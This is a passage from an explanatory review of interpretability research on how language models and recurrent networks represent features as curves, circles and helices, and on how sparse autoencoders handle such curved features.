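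They therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a sound's vector both shrinks and rotates with position. When an edit turned a real word into an invented one, the spiral version succeeded 72% of the time and the onion version 63%. For these edits, linear swaps that assumed a subspace for each position never worked, and linear swaps based on pairs of positions worked 17% of the time. But when an edit turned one real word into another, the same two kinds of swap worked 57% and 70% of the time, so linear methods failed less completely than in the small GRUs.

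The original onion edit also allowed a token's direction to turn between positions, because each neuron has its own decay rate. If a token's vector is (1, 1) and the two neurons decay by factors of 0.5 and 0.25, the same token's vector at the next position is (0.5, 0.25), which is shorter and points 18 degrees away. So the small GRUs may not use exactly the same direction at every position either. A code that turned far enough would give each position its own directions and so become linear. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle grows with network size, which might explain why the larger GRUs have separate subspaces.

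In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons to copy or reverse six numbers. Linear probes were nearly perfect on simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions in GRUs and LSTMs. These gated networks could therefore use a partly non-linear code, though Zhang and McCoy didn't look for one based on magnitude.

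Nobody appears to have run the onion test on a transformer, and the closest result is discouraging. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that in small trained transformers, a vector's length generally indicates its token's position less reliably than the vector's similarity to neighbouring vectors does.

Vector length matters in transformers for other reasons. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved the activation vectors of Pythia-410M by equal distances, changing either their length or their direction. Changing the direction damaged the model's text prediction up to 43 times more, while changing the length did more damage to its performance on subject–verb agreement. But an onion code depends on the relative sizes of the items inside a vector, and rescaling the whole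 vector leaves these unchanged.

State-space models such as Mamba seem more likely to use magnitude codes, since they also compress the past into a fixed-size state. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines how Mamba stores key-value pairs but doesn't test for a magnitude code. Its task also requires the model to look up a value by its key, whatever the order of the pairs, and an onion code is poorly suited to that kind of lookup.

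## Circles, helices and other curved features in language models

In several language models, the activation vectors for the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. As the second section explained, such a circle refutes only the claim that every feature is a single direction. Showing that a model uses the circle to calculate is harder than showing that the circle exists.

### Features that need two dimensions

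Plotting any two unrelated features against each other gives a two-dimensional cloud of points, so a plot alone can't show that a feature needs two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates divides it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

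- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- **Mixture:** on some share of the inputs b is always zero, and these inputs don't overlap with the rest.

A place's latitude and longitude might be separable. A dog's breed might be a mixture, if each breed has its own direction and no dog has two breeds.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts under any rotation:

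S(f) = min I(a; b)

The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fit into a thin band around some line (or, in more dimensions, some flat surface):

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M. If the seven days of the week are equally common and lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, their two coordinates share the least information when one axis passes through a corner. The coordinate along that axis then takes four values and the other coordinate identifies the day, so S is 1.95 bits. With ε = 0.1, no band covers more than two corners, so M is 2/7, or 29%. If seven dog breeds each have their own direction, six of them have a zero in the first breed's coordinate, so M is 6/7, or 86%.

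The definition depends only on where the points lie and how common they are, not on what they mean. The four points of the two-neuron codes form a square, which splits into two independent coordinates with S equal to zero. Under the definition, the product code is therefore two ordinary one-dimensional features, *ab* and *b*. The classification also depends on the choice of text. In documents that mention only Mondays and Thursdays, the weekday feature has just two points, so it lies on a line.

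### Circles for days, months and years

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping similar directions that SAEs had learned for GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. (The next section explains why an SAE uses many directions to represent one circle.) They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and computed the two scores. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Few other high-scoring groups had an obvious meaning, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

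The points varied most in how strongly the feature was active. This changed the radius of the circle, so the whole shape was closer to a cone, as Olah's scaling condition requires.

Engels and colleagues first called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After it prompted a discussion about the difference between non-linear and multi-dimensional features, they agreed that the circles they had found are linear in one sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They changed the title to claim only that not all features are one-dimensional.

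How well a linear probe works on a circular feature depends on what it predicts. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a probe with one score per day can identify every day correctly, because each day's point is the farthest in its own direction. But if the days are numbered from 1 to 7, the best linear prediction of the number explains only 66% of its variance, because the number drops from 7 to 1 between two neighbouring points.

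### Adding days by rotation

A circle suits calendar arithmetic because counting past the end of the week needs no extra step. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees and each later day is another 360/7 degrees (about 51.4) around the circle. Adding n days is then a rotation by n × 360/7 degrees. For example, Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, and adding four days rotates it by 205.7 degrees to 462.9, which is the same point on the circle as 102.9 degrees, or Wednesday.

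For a fixed number of days, this rotation is a linear map. If the number of days is also an input, the network has to multiply, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

where α is the day's angle and β the angle to add. The storage can be linear even though the calculation isn't.

Steering with a fixed vector fails here because each day-to-day step points in a different direction. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). The seven steps form a closed loop, so averaging them to find a "one day later" vector gives the zero vector.

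Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 on 49 prompts about days of the week, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the day prompts and 143 of the month prompts right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, although it has circular representations of both days and months.

They then edited the day's activation vector. They found a plane in which the days lay on a circle and replaced the day's point in that plane with the point for a different day. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts, so that no other copy of the day could influence the answer. In early layers of both larger models, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector, and usually more than replacing its five main principal components. They also tried points inside and outside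 Mistral's circle, and the point's angle largely determined the answer.

At layer 8, the plane found through the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task. Edits brought the average log-odds of the old answer against the new one to −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with the fitted plane. At layer 6, the same two planes gave −2.32 and 0.03, so only the SAE's plane still worked. This is good evidence that the circle is more than a product of fitting.

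These edits show that the plane carries the information about which day the prompt mentions, but not that the model adds days by rotation, since any method of adding days needs the starting day.

### Numbers as a line and several circles

Ordinary addition provides a richer case. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models represent a number a as

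h(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)]ᵀ

where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. With one circle, this is a helix, which rises as it turns. They used four, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 37 is then at 144 degrees on the circle of period 5, at 252 degrees on the circle of period 10 and at 133 degrees on the circle of period 100. The circle of period 2 shows that it is odd.

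The short periods make nearby numbers easier to distinguish. As Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* explains, 16 and 17 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, but on opposite sides for period 2, which represents parity. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found that MLP layers mainly used long periods to estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly used short ones to work out properties such as parity.

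Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. To test the helix in GPT-J, they ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation vector with the helix's approximation of the vector for the right number. The table shows how much each replacement raised the right answer's score (logit) at the best layer. Every replacement except the whole vector uses nine numbers.

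| Task | Whole vector | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Is a even or odd? | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The polynomial is also a smooth curve, so its poor result on addition shows that the helix's repeating part matters. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, which rules out the possibility that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. But plain principal components did better than the helix on three of the other tasks, so the models probably store something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

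In their account, GPT-J adds using the Clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks use that helix to produce the answer. At some layers, the nine-number helix for the sum reproduced the last token's effect better than 27 principal components did.

Kantamneni and Tegmark count the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear hypothesis. The helix is not one-dimensional, but its formula is linear in its nine terms, so the whole helix lies in a linear subspace of at most nine dimensions.

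### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2024) report in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that when Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers are off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to output 823 or 633 than 834. If it stored each number as a quantity with some noise, 834 should be the more likely error.

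Linear probes trained to place each digit of a number on its own ten-point circle got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20%, and probes that placed the whole number on a single circle were right less than 1% of the time.

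One test of whether Llama uses these circles moved a number to the opposite point on one of them. This should add 5 to the digit that circle represents, wrapping around after 9, so that 375 becomes 325. Only 10–15% of edits produced the exact intended number, and about half came close, for example with the edited digit off by one. Random replacement would produce the intended number 0.1% of the time, and a comparable edit along a straight line did so less than 1% of the time, so the circles clearly affect the output.

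The digit circles and the helix are harder to tell apart than they look. On a circle for the tens digit, 30 and 39 share a point, while on the helix's circle of period 100 they are 32 degrees apart. But if we turn the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number lies within 16.2 degrees of the point for its tens digit, and so falls short of the boundary with the next digit, which is 18 degrees from that point. A linear probe for the tens digit could therefore score perfectly on a noise-free helix. The edit doesn't separate the two accounts either, because half a turn changes the number by 50 on both circles.

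The helix might explain why so many edits failed. Changing 372 to 377 also changes the number from even to odd. If parity has its own direction, editing the units circle leaves that direction encoding "even", and the later layers receive contradictory information.

### August plus six is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, which has a twelve-month circle, adds months using the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, rather than by rotating along the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February.

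They first used DAS with rotations to locate the step where the month and the number of months combine. At the last token, they could swap the starting month with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after that block, this accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. They found no reliable circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, so the model had combined its inputs before any such circle appeared. The circle for the starting month was present throughout, but at an earlier token.

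Swaps between tasks provide more direct evidence. Copying the relevant subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition problem produced the predicted sum over 60% of the time (counting answers that were too large by exactly 100 as correct) and never made the model output a month. Month questions with underlying sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both sums mean September and would be the same point on a twelve-month circle.

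The model's mistakes also fit this account. Most came from questions that passed the end of the year, which a rotation would handle as easily as any other question. In 63% of the month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying activations into an addition problem revealed the correct sum.

The model still uses circles to add, but with periods that suit base 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on addition problems for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They could use these probes to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only by making the edited features ten times their normal size. They traced the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP block. Each neuron fires in a pattern with one of these periods and writes to the matching circle. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching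 off all the others in the block cut it only to 86%.

This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' edits, which changed the starting day before the model converted it into a number. But it shows, at least for this model, that a circular representation doesn't imply computation by rotation. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model, and they did not determine how the model converts 14 into February.

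### Whose shape is it?

Even a shape that appears where researchers expect it may represent a different quantity from the one they are studying. For example, in 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. If the model arranges its vectors for that partial product in a circle, a researcher looking for the last digit will also find a circle.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four claims separately: that a linear probe can find the concept, that its values form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this concept rather than a related one, and that the output depends on it. They applied the tests to two-digit addition and multiplication in the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices. To test the third claim, they removed the directions of related concepts and checked whether the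 evidence for the shape grew stronger.

It did so in only 19% of 1,330 cases, each a combination of model, task, layer, concept and way of preparing the data. Just 46 cases passed all four tests. The rule is strict, because it counts a shape as borrowed even if removing the related concepts changes nothing. Borrowed shapes affected the output about as often as the others, so the low pass rate means that researchers may often be naming shapes after the wrong concepts, not that the shapes have no effect.

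Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found another gap between the shape of a model's representations and how the model uses them. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about months with sums up to 96, and it got 36.3% right. They then fine-tuned it to make its number circles at layer 18 closer to perfect, without training it on answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning.

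The cleaner circles don't seem to explain the better arithmetic. Copying them into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace had the same negligible effect. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. The training evidently improved something outside the circles, which nobody has yet identified.

### Moving along the curve

If a concept's values lie on a curve, a researcher can steer a model from one value to another along the curve or straight across. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer, such as Friday, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities,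 which were usually highest for the right day, with a little probability on its neighbours.

In the table, the first pair of columns shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve. The second pair shows how far outputs strayed from that curve during steering, where lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight | Straying, along curve | Straying, straight |
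|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved the output through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made probability jump from the first day to the last, sometimes with unrelated words in between. Wurgaft and colleagues also started with a smooth change in output and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found lay closer to the activation curve than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.47–0.78 against 0.23–0.42.

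Llama's jumps suggest that its curve bends through more than two dimensions. If the days lay on a flat circle, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday would be 77 degrees from Monday, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but at only 22% of the full radius. A straight path from Monday to Thursday would therefore weaken the signal but still pass the days in order. If each day instead had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the halfway point would be half Monday and half Thursday, with no component along Tuesday or Wednesday.

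They don't suggest that vectors fail to add, since we would expect adding half of Monday and half of Thursday to give an output split between the two. Both paths also start and end at the same points, so the experiment favours the curve only if we care about the values in between. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so some resemblance between activations and outputs is unsurprising.

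*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to behaviours such as power-seeking, which, unlike the days of the week, have no obvious order. The method maps activations into a space of polynomial features, moves in a straight line there, and maps the result back, which gives a curved path in the original space. It did better than linear steering on several behaviours in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. On artificial data spread over a sphere, its advantage grew as the sphere became more sharply curved.

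Their evidence that real activations are curved is less convincing. They compress activations with an autoencoder, then divide the length of the shortest path between two points, measured by the changes it causes in the reconstructed activations, by the straight-line distance between them in the compressed space. They take ratios different from 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But if the reconstruction doubled every length, the ratio would be 2 in a perfectly flat space. A linear reconstruction that stretched one axis more than another would also make the ratio vary between pairs of points. The ratio can't distinguish stretching from curvature unless the scales match.

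Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found across 36 datasets that steering vectors worked more reliably when the individual differences between contrasting examples pointed in similar directions. Braun suggests that a line poorly approximates the behaviours that were steered less reliably, which would indirectly support the existence of curved features. Noisy examples could also produce this pattern.

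### Counting characters

The most thoroughly studied curve in a production model is involved in predicting line breaks. Much of the text language models train on wraps at a fixed width, so to predict a line break, a model has to track how many characters are already in the line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, the lines were at most 50 characters wide and the last had reached 42. With the preceding space, "tin" would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model would have to start a new line before "aluminum".

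After the first layer, a linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that would mean a typical error of about five characters. A set of 150 classifiers, one per count, also had an error of about five. Someone who compared only these scores would conclude that the count lies along a line.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count and found that the 150 averages follow a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with six dimensions accounting for 95% of their variance. The linear probe succeeds because the curve advances steadily in one direction while it winds through the others, much as we can tell how far we have climbed a spiral staircase from our height.

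They then moved the count along the curve by subtracting the average vector for the current count and adding the average vector for a different count. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter the line breaks. Deleting that subspace had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The windings help the model compare the count with the line width. If both quantities lay on a line, the dot product that an attention head computes would be proportional to count × width, which is largest when both are large, not when they are close. On a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which peaks when they match. A head can rotate one curve first, so that the peak comes when, say, ten characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do this with different offsets. Later, the model represents the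 number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary separates the cases that need a line break.

The curve is part of the calculation in this mechanism, but most of the operations on it are linear or built from dot products, and the final decision uses a weighted sum.

### Why curves arise

Modell and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derive such curves from a continuous correspondence between a concept's values and their representations. If a small change in a date or a colour produces a small change in the vector, the vectors trace a continuous path as the value changes. This path usually bends. For example, if all the vectors have the same length, the path must bend because it lies on a sphere, and a straight line meets a sphere in at most two points.

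Karkada and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the shapes to symmetry in the text itself. A simple case shows how symmetry can produce a circle. Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on the gap g between them, so that January and March are related as June and August are. Call this strength k(g), and let it be the same in both directions. Then for every month i,

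Σ_j k(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12), where λ = Σ_g k(g) cos(2πg/12)

The sine obeys the same equation with the same λ, so the cosine and sine are both patterns (eigenvectors) in the table of co-occurrences. A model that compresses the table into few dimensions will keep the patterns with the largest λ. If k is 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, the constant pattern has λ = 2, the cosine and sine that complete one cycle a year have λ = 1.87, and those that complete two have λ = 1.5. The constant pattern doesn't distinguish the months, and the one-cycle pair places them on a circle. If the model also keeps the two-cycle pair, the circle bends out of its plane, as the weekday curve in Llama seems to.

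On this explanation, a model can acquire a circle just by learning which words occur together, without needing to rotate it. That fits the results for GPT-2, which has circles for days and months but can't do the arithmetic, and for Llama-3.1-8B, which does the arithmetic on other circles.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve in terms of efficiency. A separate perpendicular direction for each of 150 counts would use up too many dimensions, while a single line would leave neighbouring counts too close together. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions is a compromise, and they found that it was optimal in a simple physical model. Both explanations can be right, since compressing a table of similarities is one way to arrive at that compromise.

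### Curved parts or a failure of linearity

The additive interpretation of these findings is that an activation vector is still a sum of features, but some terms are points on curves instead of multiples of one direction. Engels and colleagues propose a version of superposition along these lines, in which the features are irreducible and low-dimensional, and occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. The other interpretation is that the curves show the linear picture is wrong, and researchers should think about paths and distances rather than directions.

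The additive reading can be trivially true. Any seven points fit into a six-dimensional flat region, so the days of the week are guaranteed to lie in some linear subspace. The claim is informative if the subspace has few dimensions relative to the number of values, as with 150 character counts in six dimensions, or if we can replace what is in the subspace without disturbing anything else.

The second kind of evidence is now fairly strong. Feucht and colleagues copied a sum from an addition problem into a question about months by replacing one linear component of the vector and leaving the rest unchanged. The model often then named the right month, which should not have happened if the sum and its context had been entangled. The edits to character counts and weekdays worked in a similar way.

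Assigning each concept a single direction fails for these curved features. No fixed vector can be added to every day of the week to get the next day, moving in a straight line between the representations of two ages produces outputs that the model would not normally give, and a linear fit can have a high R² even when the model uses a curve. These failures matter to researchers who rely on steering vectors, even if every curve lies in a small linear subspace.

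As of August 2025, researchers knew of no variable that a pretrained language model both uses and stores non-linearly, in the sense that no linear subspace isolates it. The 2026 work described here gives better evidence that models calculate with curved features, but it doesn't provide an example of such a variable. In each case where researchers identified the variable and changed it successfully, they did so within a linear subspace. Curveball steering uses a non-linear map, but better control of a behaviour doesn't identify a variable that the model uses. The clearest exception to linearity is still the onion code, which was found in small recurrent networks that were not pretrained on language.

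But most of these searches used linear methods, so they would probably have missed a variable stored non-linearly. The best-known candidate, the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, may not exist. On a circle of period 100, adding 27 and 64 means turning by 97.2 degrees and then 230.4 degrees, which gives 91 without a carry.

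## What sparse autoencoders assume and what they can show

Researchers have to name a concept before they train a probe or run a swap, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder. They train it on millions of unlabelled activation vectors and work out what its directions mean afterwards. Many of the directions have a clear meaning, but this doesn't by itself show that the network stores features as directions, because a sparse autoencoder can only return directions, however the network stores its features.

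### Sums of a few directions

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of m numbers, called latents, and m is usually many times the length of h. The decoder rebuilds h from the latents:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

Each d_j is a learned direction of length 1. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

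The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises active latents, with λ setting the balance between them. A TopK SAE has no second term and instead keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

This design assumes that an activation vector is a sum of terms, each a single direction multiplied by a non-negative strength, and that few terms are active at once. A feature that can be +1 or −1 therefore needs two latents with opposite directions. The design also assumes that a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to tell when a feature is active. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) defines the linear representation hypothesis in nearly the same terms. An SAE assumes this hypothesis and estimates the directions and their strengths.

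An SAE can also do well on codes that violate the hypothesis, as the two-neuron example shows, so its success need not support the hypothesis. The neuron code and the product code consist of the same four points, and an SAE is trained on the points without the inputs that produced them, so it must learn the same directions for both. With four latents, it could use the positive and negative directions of the two axes. Each input would then activate two latents with strength 1 each, for a total of 2. Or it could use one direction per point, so that each input activates one latent with strength √2, about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct every point exactly, so the second has the lower penalty.

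The latent for the point (−1, −1) then means "statement about the present" in the neuron code and "question about the present" in the product code. All four latents have a clear meaning in both codes, although the product code is non-linear in *a*. The SAE has no latent for *a* or *b*, even in the neuron code.

### Readable features that don't add up

An activation vector is not necessarily the sum of all its features, even if a linear function can read each one. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal's vector is a combination of these attributes. Some later circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses. A dot product can recover any of the 1,000 animal features or 50 attribute features,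 at least approximately.

With two attributes, the elephant's vector might be (0.8, −0.6), meaning large and not furry. When the text mentions an elephant, the elephant feature has the value 1, size has 0.8 and furriness has −0.6. The elephant term equals (0.8, −0.6), and the two attribute terms also add up to (0.8, −0.6). The sum of all three is (1.6, −1.2), which is twice the actual vector. Halving every value would correct the sum, but then no latent would have the value that the model's circuits read.

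An SAE therefore has to favour one description. If its latents stand for animals, a circuit that reads size will seem to depend a little on each of a thousand latents, whereas if they stand for attributes, every fact about elephants will seem to depend on fifty of them. So even if an SAE has no "size" latent, the model may still represent size linearly, and a probe could find that representation immediately.

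In this model, an elephant is a bundle of attributes, and a circuit that stores facts about elephants responds to the whole bundle. Describing the circuit through fifty separate attributes makes it look much more complicated than it is, which is a reason not to count only the attributes as real features. The example is hypothetical and shows only that readability and decomposition are separate claims that need separate evidence.

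### Covering a circle with narrow directions

An SAE can also do well on a feature that isn't a single direction. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, seven latents can reconstruct them perfectly by using one direction for each day. Each latent has an obvious meaning, but no single latent shows that the days form a circle.

For a feature that varies continuously, the SAE can divide the circle into stretches. Suppose that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that n evenly spaced directions each stand for the nearest stretch. The best approximation to a point at an angle θ from its nearest direction d is (cos θ)d, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. Since θ is at most π/n on either side, the average is

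E = ½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

The table gives this error, the average total strength of the latents, and the loss for λ = 0.1.

| Directions | Active at once | Squared error | Total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.90 | 0.272 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.97 | 0.147 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.27 | 0.127 |

With 16 directions, the SAE explains 98.7% of the variance, and doubling n again would cut the error to about a quarter. The last row is the solution that an interpreter might prefer, in which four directions at right angles describe the whole plane exactly. But it has a higher loss than the 16 narrow directions, because two latents have to be active at once. (A trained SAE would make all the strengths slightly smaller, which doesn't change the order.)

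Researchers call this tiling, and the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a real example. Gurnee and colleagues first found the curve through ten latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. One latent fired when the line was about 35 to 55 characters long, and another at about 45 to 65. Two neighbouring latents were active for most counts. Together, the ten latents reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

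### Whether curves use up an SAE's capacity

If narrower tiles keep lowering the loss, an SAE might use its latents to tile common curves instead of finding rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model this as an allocation problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that its loss with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is small, the loss falls slowly, so another tile always lowers it further.

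In the best allocation of N latents, adding one more latent to any feature brings the same benefit, so the number of latents for feature i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). The number of features found grows in proportion to N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and all the others were single directions. With β much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

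Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. They tentatively put α at 0.5–0.7, because the firing rates of latents in two SAEs for Gemma 2 fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative, which is on the harmless side of the threshold. They also found few latents in Gemma 2 2B that point in nearly the same direction as another, whereas heavy tiling would produce many.

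Their strongest evidence against the worry comes from training SAEs on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres of higher dimension, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the thousands. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as weekday activations in language models do, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis.

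A likely reason is that whether a latent passes a fixed threshold depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. A latent that fires within 22.5 degrees of its direction for vectors of length 1 will fire within 62 degrees for vectors of length 2, so it can't stand for one narrow range of directions. Michaud and colleagues report these tests only for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which both use thresholds. Their result may not extend to TopK SAEs, which avoid this problem by comparing latents with one another.

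Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence from a real curve. Crosscoders of three different sizes divided the character counts into very similar ranges, so the larger ones didn't simply use narrower ranges. Some latents did split differently, with several covering the same range of counts but responding more strongly to different line widths.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what trained SAEs do with curved features. They model an activation vector as an additive mixture of manifolds:

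h = Σ_{i∈S} f_i(m_i)

S is the small set of features active on an input, m_i is a point on the i-th manifold, and f_i places that point in activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model is the ordinary linear hypothesis with one direction per feature. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to define their terms precisely and don't claim that networks satisfy it.

An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

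- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents is active for every point, and its directions span the subspace that contains the manifold.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own region, and latents for different regions are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** each point activates several latents, and these sets overlap and change along the manifold, so that no small group accounts for the whole.

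They count both shattering and dilution as tiling. They also prove that capture is possible if the dictionary contains a suitable group, its directions overlap little, and the reconstruction is good. The proof assumes an ideal method for choosing the latents, which a trained encoder may not match.

Their definition of capture allows no more directions than the subspace has dimensions, which is too strict for an SAE whose latents can't be negative. Two directions span the plane of a circle, but their non-negative combinations reach only the arc between them. A full circle centred on the origin needs at least three directions. So an SAE can fail to meet the definition because of the constraint on its latents, even if it represents the circle with few of them.

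For a test with known answers, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They generated two million training vectors, each the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 directions on these vectors, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once. For each shape, they selected a few latents and measured how much of that shape's contribution those latents reconstructed.

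Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, redundant latents diluted each shape. This peak is surprisingly low, because four shapes need ten or eleven coordinates on average. Another measure, how cleanly the latents fall into one group per shape, was best at about 8 to 16 active latents, which fits that number better.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and looked at concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages and years. None of the SAEs captured these concepts compactly. Reconstruction of a concept kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number its dimension would require, which they classify as dilution. For the concept of years, some latents followed the last digit and so fired every ten years, while others carried information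 about the decade.

### Finding the groups again

If each latent covers only a piece of a curve, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. The search that found the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral grouped latents with similar directions. This works when latents for neighbouring pieces point in similar directions, but it would fail on the four-direction solution in the table, because its directions are perpendicular or opposite.

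Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active instead. They set s_i to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i )

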